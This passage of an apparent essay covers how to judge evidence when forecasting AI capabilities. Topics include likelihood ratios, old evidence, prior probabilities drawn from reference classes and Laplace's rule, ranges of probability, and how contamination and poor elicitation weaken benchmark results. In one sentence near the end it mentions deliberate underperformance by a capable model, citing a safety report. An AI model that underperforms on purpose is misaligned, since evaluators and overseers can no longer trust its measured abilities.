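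The likelihood ratio still depends on how the forecaster weights the different ways the trend could fail. If she put 60% of the weight on the trend stopping in 2028, rather than 20%, the ratio would be only 1.6, so she should publish the weights too. Some philosophers think the likelihood ratio and the difference between posterior and prior probability are answers to different questions, and this seems right. The forecaster should publish the likelihood ratio because readers can combine it with their own priors, while a particular reader can use the difference to decide how far to change her plans.

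### Can a known record confirm a new model?

The forecaster made her prediction before she saw the result, but the builders of most forecasting models already knew the benchmark record and often fitted their models to it. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that known evidence of this kind is a serious problem for Bayesians.

If a forecaster is certain of E, then P(E) = 1, and P(H and E) = P(H). It follows that

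P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H)

By Glymour's reasoning, evidence that is already known leaves the probability of a hypothesis unchanged. Yet scientists do take known facts as support. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions when Einstein found, in November 1915, that general relativity gave the right orbit. Almost everyone counts this as strong evidence for his theory. If Glymour's reasoning is applied, it gave the theory no support, and METR's record up to 2025 would give no support to any model that someone built in 2026.

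Garber suggested that Einstein learned a logical fact, namely that his theory implies Mercury's known orbit. A forecaster might similarly build a model from data on chips and algorithms, and only then find that it implies a doubling time of about seven months. She would learn something from this unless she had chosen the model's settings to produce that result. Critics object that the evidence for relativity was supposed to be Mercury's orbit, not Einstein's derivation. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of Garber's type can solve the problem, but that ordinary Bayesian methods can.

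One such method is to ask how probable the record would be on each hypothesis, whether or not the recorded events have already happened. A good statistical model gives a probability to every possible record, including the actual one. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence* says that in cases like Einstein's, scientists mistakenly thought the evidence was irrelevant to the theory, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and then discovered that the ratio was much higher. Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error.

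This way out is harder for strict subjectivists, for whom probabilities are a person's actual beliefs. They have to ask what the forecaster would have believed if she had not known the record. Glymour doubted that anyone could cleanly remove one fact from everything else a person knows. His doubt seems justified for AI, because someone who had missed the progress since 2019 would have quite different ideas about which forecasts were worth considering. Colin Howson co-wrote three editions of a book defending hard-line subjectivism but later moved away from that view, according to Error Statistics' *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017).

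The likelihood approach is the most useful for forecasting. Under it, a known record can confirm a model to the extent that the model might have failed to fit it. A line with an adjustable slope would fit almost any steady growth, so the chance of a good fit might be 0.9 if the model is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. A model whose builder fixed every setting from data on chips and algorithms might have a 0.5 chance of coming within a month of the observed doubling time if it is right and a 0.05 chance if it is wrong, a ratio of 10.

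The same data can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. If growth is exponential, METR's data are good evidence that the doubling time has been about seven months. They are weaker evidence that growth is exponential rather than following some similar curve, and they give little evidence, if any, about whether the growth will last until 2029.

### Does a successful prediction count for more?

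Philosophers say a theory accommodates evidence when someone builds the theory to fit evidence already known. Predictivism is the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher 1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper among its supporters.

Predictivism is hard to believe if it is only a claim about dates. Suppose two forecasters independently publish the same line with the same slope, one the day before METR's result and the other the day after, without having seen it. The result can hardly support one line more than the other. A better version of predictivism is about whether the result helped to shape the hypothesis. If it did, the hypothesis was bound to fit, so the result could not have counted against it. By this standard, Mercury's orbit still supports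 relativity, provided Einstein did not use it to build the theory.

A forecaster can apply this idea by fitting her curve to results up to 2023 and checking it against those from 2024 and 2025. This check is useful, but she has probably already seen the later results and may have picked a type of curve that she knew would fit them. Only results that nobody has seen yet are completely free of this problem.

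Barnes offers another explanation for the appeal of predictions in *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008). He argues that a successful prediction is evidence of the predictor's general credibility, using Mendeleev, the chemist who devised the periodic table, as an example. Similarly, if a forecaster's published range proves correct, we have reason to trust her other forecasts, unless we noticed her only because she was right. If 100 forecasters each have a 5% chance of being right by luck, at least one of them almost certainly will be.

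Successful prediction may matter more when less theory is available. *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* argues that economists who are not committed to orthodox theory should often demand successful forecasts rather than accept a good fit to past data. This applies even more strongly to AI capabilities, where forecasters have no orthodox theory.

### Norton's case against a universal logic

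Norton thinks that no single logic of induction works everywhere, and that whether an inference is good depends on facts about its subject. Marie Curie made about a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and concluded that its crystals always have the same form as those of barium chloride. Her sample was also in Paris, but she didn't conclude that all radium chloride is. Chemists already knew that a crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, which justified her inference about the crystals. A forecaster who extends a trend line should likewise be able to name the facts that make the extension reasonable, such as developers' plans for computing power.

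Several of Norton's objections are aimed at Bayesians in particular. One is that probabilities cannot represent complete ignorance. Suppose someone has no evidence at all about when AI will first complete month-long projects. If she spreads her credence evenly over the years from 2027 to 2046, she is 95% sure that it won't happen in 2027, and gives a probability of 0.15 to its happening by the end of 2029. If she instead spreads her credence evenly over two options, "by the end of 2029" and "later", that 0.15 becomes 0.5. Without any evidence, her choice of how to divide up the future can make her nearly certain about 2027 or change her forecast for 2029. Norton's explanation is that a low probability expresses disbelief, which is different from having no idea.

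Bayesians can reply that these numbers are only opinions, which evidence will correct. Norton answers that nothing in the theory marks the point at which opinion becomes support. Bayesians can also represent ignorance by a set of probabilities, perhaps every value between 0 and 1, but Norton replies that this gives up the central idea that a probability measures support. Someone who needs to make a forecast may not mind, because a range from 0.15 to 0.5 is an honest report of how little she knows, even if using it gives up that idea.

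Norton also argues that the rules of probability do not by themselves justify learning from experience. Rudolf Carnap at first gave the same probability to every complete description of the world. If four successive models can each land on or off the trend line, this approach gives each of the 16 possible sequences a probability of 1/16. After three models have landed on the line, the two remaining sequences are equally probable, so the fourth model still has a 1/2 probability of landing on it. Carnap changed the weights so that past cases would affect the probabilities of future ones. For Norton, this shows that the inductive assumption came from Carnap and not from the rules of probability. A Bayesian can agree and say that the rules are there to keep such assumptions consistent with one another, which Norton himself lists among their main virtues.

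Hypotheses that nobody has thought of are more of a problem in practice. A forecaster who has not imagined a training method that someone will invent in 2028 has given no probability to the futures in which it exists. Bayesians answer, fairly, that we cannot expect any logic to supply new ideas. The forecaster can set aside some probability for "something else", but she will struggle to say how probable this year's result was if "something else" is true.

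Bayesians often defend their theory with betting arguments, which show that a person whose credences break the rules of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Norton objects that this replaces a question about evidence with one about how to act. Whether the fossil record supports evolution, for example, does not depend on anyone's bets. The objection is much weaker for capability forecasts, because officials and companies have to act on them. Norton grants that the betting rules make most sense at a racetrack or in an engineering project, and forecasting AI capabilities is much closer to those cases than to interpreting the fossil record.

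The philosopher of physics John Earman complained that Norton undervalues the Bayesian account. Norton called this a fair rebuke and said he was only disputing the claim that the account applies universally. He wants people to show, case by case, that probabilities are appropriate. In AI forecasting, they are usually appropriate when many models have been measured and the amount of noise is known. There is much less justification for assigning a probability to the claim that AI will ever run a country well.

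### Matching the standard to the job

Popper's standard is most useful before a result comes in, when the forecaster should write down her range and say which measurements would count against her. When someone else reports a striking result, she should ask Mayo's question about how easily the search could have produced it anyway. To learn what might end a trend, she should compare explanations of it and use what she finds to set the weights in her likelihoods.

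An analyst who publishes evidence for readers who disagree with one another should give likelihood ratios and name the rival hypotheses. Rough figures are enough, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can often put upper and lower bounds on a ratio even when the likelihoods themselves are vague. If she puts the ratio between 1.6 and 4, a reader with a prior of 0.3 will have a posterior between 0.41 and 0.63. For a decision that depends on whether AI will have some ability by a certain date, she needs a Bayesian posterior, because none of the other standards produces a probability.

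The deductive account is most useful when a prediction fails. If next year's model has a horizon 1.4 times this year's instead of the predicted 3.4 times, then either the trend hypothesis or one of the auxiliary assumptions is false. Growth may have slowed, or METR's testers may not have brought out the model's best performance. The forecaster can't tell which from logic alone, but she has a list of things to check before she abandons the trend.

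## Setting a starting probability

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a prior, so a forecaster has to get her first prior from somewhere else. If the event is common, she can count past cases, as an insurer does when it prices a policy from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call this set of cases a reference class. For an event that has never happened, the best she can do is count events that resemble it.

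Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated a starting probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability of AGI by a given year someone should assign if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI. The answer doesn't depend on how good AI systems have become, so a forecaster can use it as a prior and then add benchmark results without counting them twice.

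### Which past cases to count

Davidson relied most on ambitious technologies that experts thought feasible and that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists about ten successes. In 1927, for example, nobody knew that DNA carries genetic information, and by 1957 biologists understood how DNA, RNA and proteins are related. The successes took 78 years on average, which suggests a 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 chance of success in the first year of trying. But he picked these cases because they succeeded, and AGI may be harder than any of them, so his more cautious estimate was 1 in 300.

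Inventions that transform work and society are much rarer. Davidson found two good candidates in the past 10,000 years: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Simple counting gives a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year. He thought such inventions were more likely in years when technology as a whole advances faster, and after adjusting for this he put the chance at no more than 1 in 130 a year. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 40, even though both are based on the same two events.

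He gave less weight to two other classes. The first, technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, gave him an upper limit of about 1 in 100, because applying a higher figure to all of them would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs in the following decade. The second was notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

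AGI fits all these classes and many others. Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, lists more that reviewers suggested, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* states the general difficulty: we can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies within a class of cases. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability, including subjectivism, have versions of the same problem. A subjectivist can avoid it by accepting any coherent prior, but then her probability gives nobody else a reason to act on it.

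Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to some condition, so that no single number is the real one. He concedes that a forecaster still has to decide which number to rely on. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that someone who makes thousands of similar predictions can use statistics to limit this problem. The same tools cannot solve it for an individual case, such as the arrival of AGI.

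### Laplace's rule and a lower starting point

The forecaster also has to account for the years in which people tried and failed to build AGI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem when he asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any trials, every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes in N trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then (s + 1)/(N + 2). This is the observed success rate with two imaginary trials added, one success and one failure.

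For AGI, each year since 1956 counts as a failure. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72. To find the chance over ten years, she multiplies the chances of failure:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88

This leaves a chance of about 12% that someone will build AGI within ten years.

Laplace's rule clearly sets the starting probability of AGI too high. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The rule doesn't account for how long ambitious projects usually take. Davidson compares using it to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for about another month.

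His remedy is to keep the one imaginary success and add more imaginary failures. Let f be the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success in the first trial, before any failures. One success among 1/f imaginary trials gives the right starting chance, and after n real failures this becomes:

Chance of success in the next trial = 1/(1/f + n)

Setting f = 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(1/f + n + m − 1). With 70 failures and ten more years to come, Davidson's reference classes give:

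| Basis for f | f | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 12% |
| Ambitious research, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Transformative inventions, upper limit | 1/130 | 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Ambitious research, cautious | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious research, lower limit | 1/3000 | 0.3% |

When f is low, past failures reduce the probability of AGI only slightly. Seventy years of failure lower the chance for the next year from 1/2 to 1/72 under Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 under Davidson's preferred value. Someone who gives AGI a 0.3% chance over the next decade therefore can't defend that estimate by pointing to 70 years of failure. On this model, she must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take thousands of years.

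A forecaster can choose f by judging the chance of success over many years of effort, without thinking about a first trial. A value of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years and a 50% chance in the first 299, and many people will have at least a rough opinion about whether those figures are reasonable. This answers a fair objection from a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut thing with a sensible probability.

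Davidson also set aside a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, which sharply lowers the forecast from Laplace's rule. Under the rule, the chance of 70 failures in a row was only 1/71, whereas they were certain if AGI is impossible. The failures therefore raise the probability that AGI is impossible from 10% to 89%, and the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 12% to 1.4%. With f = 1/300, the 70 failures were 81% likely even if AGI is possible, so the ten-year chance falls only from 2.6% to 2.3%. Laplace's rule now gives the lower forecast of the two, which is a good reason not to trust its original 12%.

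### What counts as a trial

Using a year as the length of a trial is arbitrary. Under Laplace's rule, changing the trial from a year to a month raises the estimated chance of AGI in the first decade of research from 91% to 99%. The forecaster can largely avoid this problem by choosing f to match a fixed judgement, such as a 10% chance in the first 20 years, because a shorter trial then gets a smaller f.

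Whether she counts time or effort matters much more. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers had ever spent on AI. He took 4.3% a year as the typical growth of a research field and about 11% as the growth of AI, so a calendar year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. This increases both the number of past failures and the number of future chances. With f = 1/300 for a typical year, the ten-year figure rises from 2.6% to 5%.

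He also tried counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute yet used to develop an AI system. His central estimates for AGI by the end of 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted compute. The compute estimate was highest because spending was rising quickly while computing got cheaper, and it depends heavily on a forecast of spending. His "conservative" assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

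In March 2021, Davidson averaged these approaches and estimated an 8% probability of AGI by the end of 2036. Other plausible inputs gave probabilities from 1% to 18%. The estimate is now outdated because its inputs are more than five years old and he deliberately left out what AI systems could do.

AGI also requires much more than the running claim about software. Any system that met Davidson's definition could complete month-long software projects, so the running claim is at least as probable as AGI by the same date. For the three years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, the probability of AGI is 0.8% if f = 1/300 and 4% if f = 1/2, and these figures are only lower limits for the running claim. The forecaster could instead start from measured trends, as many forecasting models do, but she could not then count the same trends again as evidence.

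### Are these numbers worth anything?

The best-known criticism of AI probability estimates is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that forecasters have only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

The first is induction from past cases. They say there is no adequate reference class for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely someone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

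A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency varies with size. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far more tenuous than anything in the asteroid calculation.

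The remaining option is a subjective estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A good record on other questions would not show whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another does too but never gives a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

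Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about existential risk in public policy, and they accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones. Some of their argument still applies to capabilities. The brain comparison is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, so if it is tenuous, any capability forecast that relies on it is too. The argument about track records applies much less. Out of 100 similar claims, about three should come true if each has a probability of 2.6%, and about 12 if each has a probability of 12%, so a few years of forecasts could show which figure was nearer. Their main complaint about milestones is that the precise ones are often trivial. For example, they agreed with a 96% forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, because the forecasting site Metaculus had defined parity by exam results.

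One reply to the sceptics is that decisions rely on some probability, even if no one writes it down. Suppose a government can spend $50 million on a plan that will save $1 billion if AGI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. The plan is worth its cost if the probability of AGI in that time is above 5%. An official who rejects the plan as not worth the money is acting as if the probability is lower, even if they call all the estimates unreliable. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they could be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary if the forecasts are so unreliable.

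This reply shows that the official needs a number, but not that the public should accept hers. Sarma and colleagues suggest relying less on the number. Defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. This works well for cheap preparations. It helps less with expensive ones, because somebody still has to decide which plausible contingencies to fund.

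### How much evidence outweighs a prior

Another reply, from subjectivists, is that enough evidence outweighs moderate differences between priors. Suppose one forecaster uses f = 1/2 and another uses f = 1/300, so that their priors for AGI within ten years are 12% (odds of 10 to 71) and 2.6% (10 to 369). To go above 50%, the first forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 7.1, and the second needs a ratio above 36.9.

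| Combined likelihood ratio | From a prior of 12% | From a prior of 2.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 10% |
| 16 | 69% | 30% |
| 64 | 90% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |

Three independent results with a ratio of 4 each would convince both forecasters that AGI within ten years is more likely than not. After only two, the first would still put the probability above 50% and the second below it. The first forecaster's odds are always 5.2 times the second's, but this makes little practical difference once both probabilities are above 95%.

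The two forecasters also have to agree on the likelihood ratios, and they may not if they expect the claim to fail in different ways. More extreme priors take much more evidence to overcome. A forecaster who starts from f = 1/3000 needs a ratio of about 307. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that priors dominate forecasts of extinction because there is hardly any evidence that could shift them. Capability forecasters are better off because they get new test results every few months.

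### Giving a range

A forecaster who sees no good reason to prefer 12% to 2.6% can start with a range instead of choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks why a person's credence in severe global warming should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Defenders of imprecise probabilities answer that the evidence is often too thin to justify a single number. They represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions, which gives each claim a lowest and a highest probability, as Mahtani explains in a handbook chapter also called *Imprecise Probabilities*. The forecaster updates every function in the set by Bayes' theorem, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises a range of 2.6% to 12% to one of 30% to 69%.

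This position is between those of the sceptics and the ordinary Bayesians. Someone who holds it admits that her evidence doesn't justify a precise probability, but she can still learn from new evidence and rule some probabilities out.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends a related method and illustrates it with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, so between one and four of the six sides have a star. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility, and the gap between them measures your ignorance. A single estimate of 1/3, based on the three sides you have seen, would hide that gap. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on a probability, particularly when an analyst combines experts who contradict one another.

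If the forecaster expresses complete ignorance with a range from 0 to 1, no likelihood ratio will narrow it, because Bayes' theorem leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and the updated values between them still cover the whole range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it is a widespread problem for imprecise views, while Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it. The range from 2.6% to 12% avoids it only because the forecaster had already decided that f lies between 1/300 and 1/2, and complete ignorance would give her no grounds for deciding that.

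New evidence can even widen a range. Suppose she thinks the probability that an unreleased model has passed a test is between 0.1 and 0.9. A friend who knows the result tosses a fair coin out of her sight and tells her truthfully that it landed heads if and only if the model passed. Her probability for heads was exactly 0.5, but now it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Philosophers call this dilation and often cite it as an objection to imprecise probabilities, though Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur under a broader class of theories.

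The most serious problem with using a range arises when she has to act. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrated this with a pair of bets, adapted here with different numbers. The first bet wins her $95 if AGI arrives within ten years and loses her $5 if it doesn't. The second loses her $90 if AGI arrives in that time and wins her $10 if it doesn't. With a range of 2.6% to 12%, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other, so she may turn down both, even though taking both would win her $5 whatever happens. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them.

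The government's $50 million plan raises the same difficulty because its break-even probability of 5% lies inside her range. She could adopt a further rule, such as guarding against the outcome she would most regret, which would probably lead her to pay for the plan. If the plan cost $10 million, it would be worth paying for at either end of the range, so she would not need to choose.

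## Judging what a benchmark result shows

Forecasters often change their minds because of a benchmark score. Suppose a new model passes a test of software projects that would each take a professional a day. To conclude that it can do day-long projects in general, a forecaster has to assume that the solutions were not in its training data, that the grader could tell good work from bad, and that the test projects resemble the ones she cares about. If the model had failed, she would have to assume that the testers had elicited its best work before concluding that it couldn't do such projects. She can rarely be certain of any of these auxiliary assumptions, but she can give each one a probability and include it in the likelihoods.

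### What contamination does to a pass

Suppose a model with the ability would pass this test with a probability of 0.9, and a model without it would pass with a probability of 0.05, through luck or lax grading. A pass then favors the ability by 18 to 1. With contamination, though, a model without the ability would pass with a probability of 0.8. If the chance of contamination is 30%, the probability of a pass without the ability is an average over the two cases:

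0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

The likelihood ratio is now 0.9/0.275, or about 3.3. A forecaster who gave the ability a probability of 0.2 before the test would raise it to 0.45, compared with 0.82 after a clean test. Even a 5% chance of contamination cuts the ratio from 18 to about 10.

A pass also makes contamination more probable. If an able model passes equally often whether or not it has seen the answers, her credence in contamination rises from 0.3 to about 0.6. A surprisingly high score is therefore a good reason to look for leaked answers.

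The best check is a second test with unpublished questions. If the model passes that too, her credence that it has the ability rises from 0.45 to 0.94. If it fails, her credence drops to about 0.08, lower than where she began.

Repeating the original test helps much less. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues criticize a common score, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because it often gives unstable and misleading rankings when there are few attempts. It can also make an unreliable model look good: a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a pass@10 of 65%. They propose a Bayesian estimate of the success rate instead. In its simplest form this is Laplace's rule again, so 8 successes in 10 attempts give an estimate of 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.94. More attempts would narrow the interval but would not reduce the 30% chance that the model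 had seen the answers, because having seen them would affect every attempt.

### Inferring how a model solves a task

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a contribution to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives a general form of this calculation for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind most of these scores. The evaluator starts with priors over the strategies a model might be using. For addition, these could include a general algorithm and a huge table of memorized sums. She then asks how probable the score is on each strategy, given what the task demands. The score also depends on auxiliary factors, such as the format of the prompt, so she averages over the possible conditions:

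P(score | strategy) = Σ P(score | strategy, condition) × P(condition | strategy)

The contamination example has just two conditions, answers seen and answers unseen.

How a model adds matters to a forecaster because the method determines how the model will do on sums it has never seen. A memorized table and an algorithm could both handle three-digit sums, but only the algorithm would work on thirty-digit ones.

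The framework's most debatable claim is that behavior is weaker evidence about an LLM's strategies than about a person's. Psychologists know a good deal about the strategies people use, and about how attention, motivation and memory affect their results. Researchers have much weaker priors about LLMs and don't understand well which other factors affect a model's score, so many hypotheses fit the same score. According to the framework, mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same behavior.

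The contamination example supports this up to a point. If there is a 1% chance that a human candidate had memorized the answers, her pass has a likelihood ratio of about 16, compared with 3.3 for the model's pass on the same test.

Looking inside a network can reveal an ability that its scores don't show. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but memorized answers interfered with it on new sums until a later phase of training removed them. Someone who saw only the scores from before that phase could easily have concluded that the network had no general method.

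But the argument is mostly about ordinary benchmarks. The ratio was 3.3 because of the risk that answers had leaked, and fresh questions would restore it to 18 without anyone looking inside the model. Experimenters can also test the same model thousands of times, changing one word of the prompt at a time, without the model remembering earlier attempts, which they can't do with people. A carefully designed experiment on a model's behavior could therefore be more informative than a similar one on a person.

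Some pairs of strategies would remain hard to tell apart. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) points out that when models and people behave differently, their mechanisms must differ, but similar behavior doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

Evidence from interpretability is also limited. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods for matching a model's internal states to psychological categories are too fragile, and that researchers should combine them with severe tests of behavior. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a model's understanding is spread across "a motley mix of mechanisms", so the question of whether it reasons or memorizes may have no single answer. The running claim about software concerns agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Agentic Large Language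 Models* (2026) considers causal evidence about mechanisms the strongest kind but finds little of it for agents, so for now anyone forecasting month-long projects has to rely on behavior.

### Why failures are harder to interpret

If the model fails a clean test, the forecaster compares how likely it was to fail with the ability and without it. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. If elicitation was good enough that an able model would fail only 10% of the time, the failure favors inability by about 10 to 1. If an able model would fail half the time, the ratio is about 2 to 1. The forecaster might use that second estimate if she thinks the testers' set-up was equally likely to be good or so poor that an able model would fail 90% of the time.

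Contamination mainly weakens the evidence from a pass, and poor elicitation mainly weakens the evidence from a failure:

| | A pass favors ability by | A failure favors inability by |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test, good elicitation | 18 | 9.5 |
| 30% chance of contamination | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Clean test, able model fails half the time | 10 | 1.9 |

Millière and Rathkopf explain the asymmetry by distinguishing performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that people who study LLMs often doubt that good performance shows competence, but seldom doubt that poor performance shows a lack of it.

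Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than LLMs at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The amount of computation a model is allowed can matter just as much. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state for as many rounds as the experimenter allows before it answers. In one question, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was "too big", and the model had to decide what that was. It favored "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more, so a test that allowed only a few rounds would have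 recorded a failure.

A capable model might also fail on purpose. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously should assign a higher probability to a capable model failing, which makes any failure weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

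Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a difficulty in a test is part of the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that LLMs could match people on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which LLMs do unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. For a forecaster, the answer depends on the claim. The running claim allows ordinary programming tools, so a failure without them barely counts against it, though it would count a good deal against a claim about reasoning without tools.

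*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if there is no equally good explanation on which the model has it. The rule is sensible, but someone could abuse it to defend any claim of ability by always blaming the prompt. Repeated failures make that excuse less plausible. If four teams use separate set-ups, and a model with the ability would have an independent 50% chance of failing in each, then four failures favor inability by about 13 to 1. If the teams all copied one set-up that was equally likely to be good or poor, the ratio would be only about 2.5 to 1.

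### Why "no model can do X" has aged badly

In late 2024, the best AI model could solve about 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, which its makers had kept unpublished to prevent contamination. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as expecting the hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Little more than a month after the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 model solved 25%. This didn't refute Tao's forecast, because o3 may have solved only the easier problems. But by September 2026 AI had reached 94%, which is hard to reconcile with it.

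"No model can do X" is a claim about every existing model and every way of prompting it, but it is usually based on tests of a few models with a few prompts. A single success refutes it, and Lampinen showed that this success may come from an existing model.

The claim has very little support as a forecast, though people also tend to treat it as one. Suppose today's models have a 0.95 probability of failing if the ability will arrive within two years, and are certain to fail if it won't. Their failure then favors "not within two years" by only about 1.05 to 1. The record of such claims is probably also selective, since people remember the ones that proved false and researchers like to publish tasks just beyond current models.

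It is better to report a failure together with a dated forecast, so that readers learn what AI can't yet do without concluding that it never will. Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task, but he predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. Millière writes in *Research Topics* that standard industry benchmarks "often lack construct validity and are easy to game". Keeping the questions secret doesn't guarantee construct validity. If developers train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, it may get much better at that kind of puzzle. Its higher score would then reflect a real improvement, but it would be a mistake to treat the score as a measure of reasoning in general.

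Testers can look for this problem by measuring the same ability in two ways. Hu and Frank asked models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was the better sentence, and separately compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. Answering also required an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a different skill.

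*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes building a system that plainly lacks the ability a benchmark is meant to measure and seeing whether it gets the same score. If it does, the score is likely even without the ability, so the score can't be strong evidence of the ability. The paper applies this test to claims that AI has human-like cognition, which most forecasters don't need to establish. Millière and Rathkopf warn against assuming that a model lacks an ability just because it solves the problem differently from people. They are right about capability forecasts, since an employer needs a method that keeps working on new projects, whether or not a person would use it.

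### From the benchmark to the workplace

Benchmarks and workplaces can give very different impressions of the same technology. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 solved one task in MirrorCode, a programming benchmark by Epoch and METR, in 14 hours and for $251. Epoch and METR believe the task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* that agents inside OpenAI completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026. These results are compatible, since one solved task doesn't establish a success rate, but together they make it hard to say how long a task AI can do.

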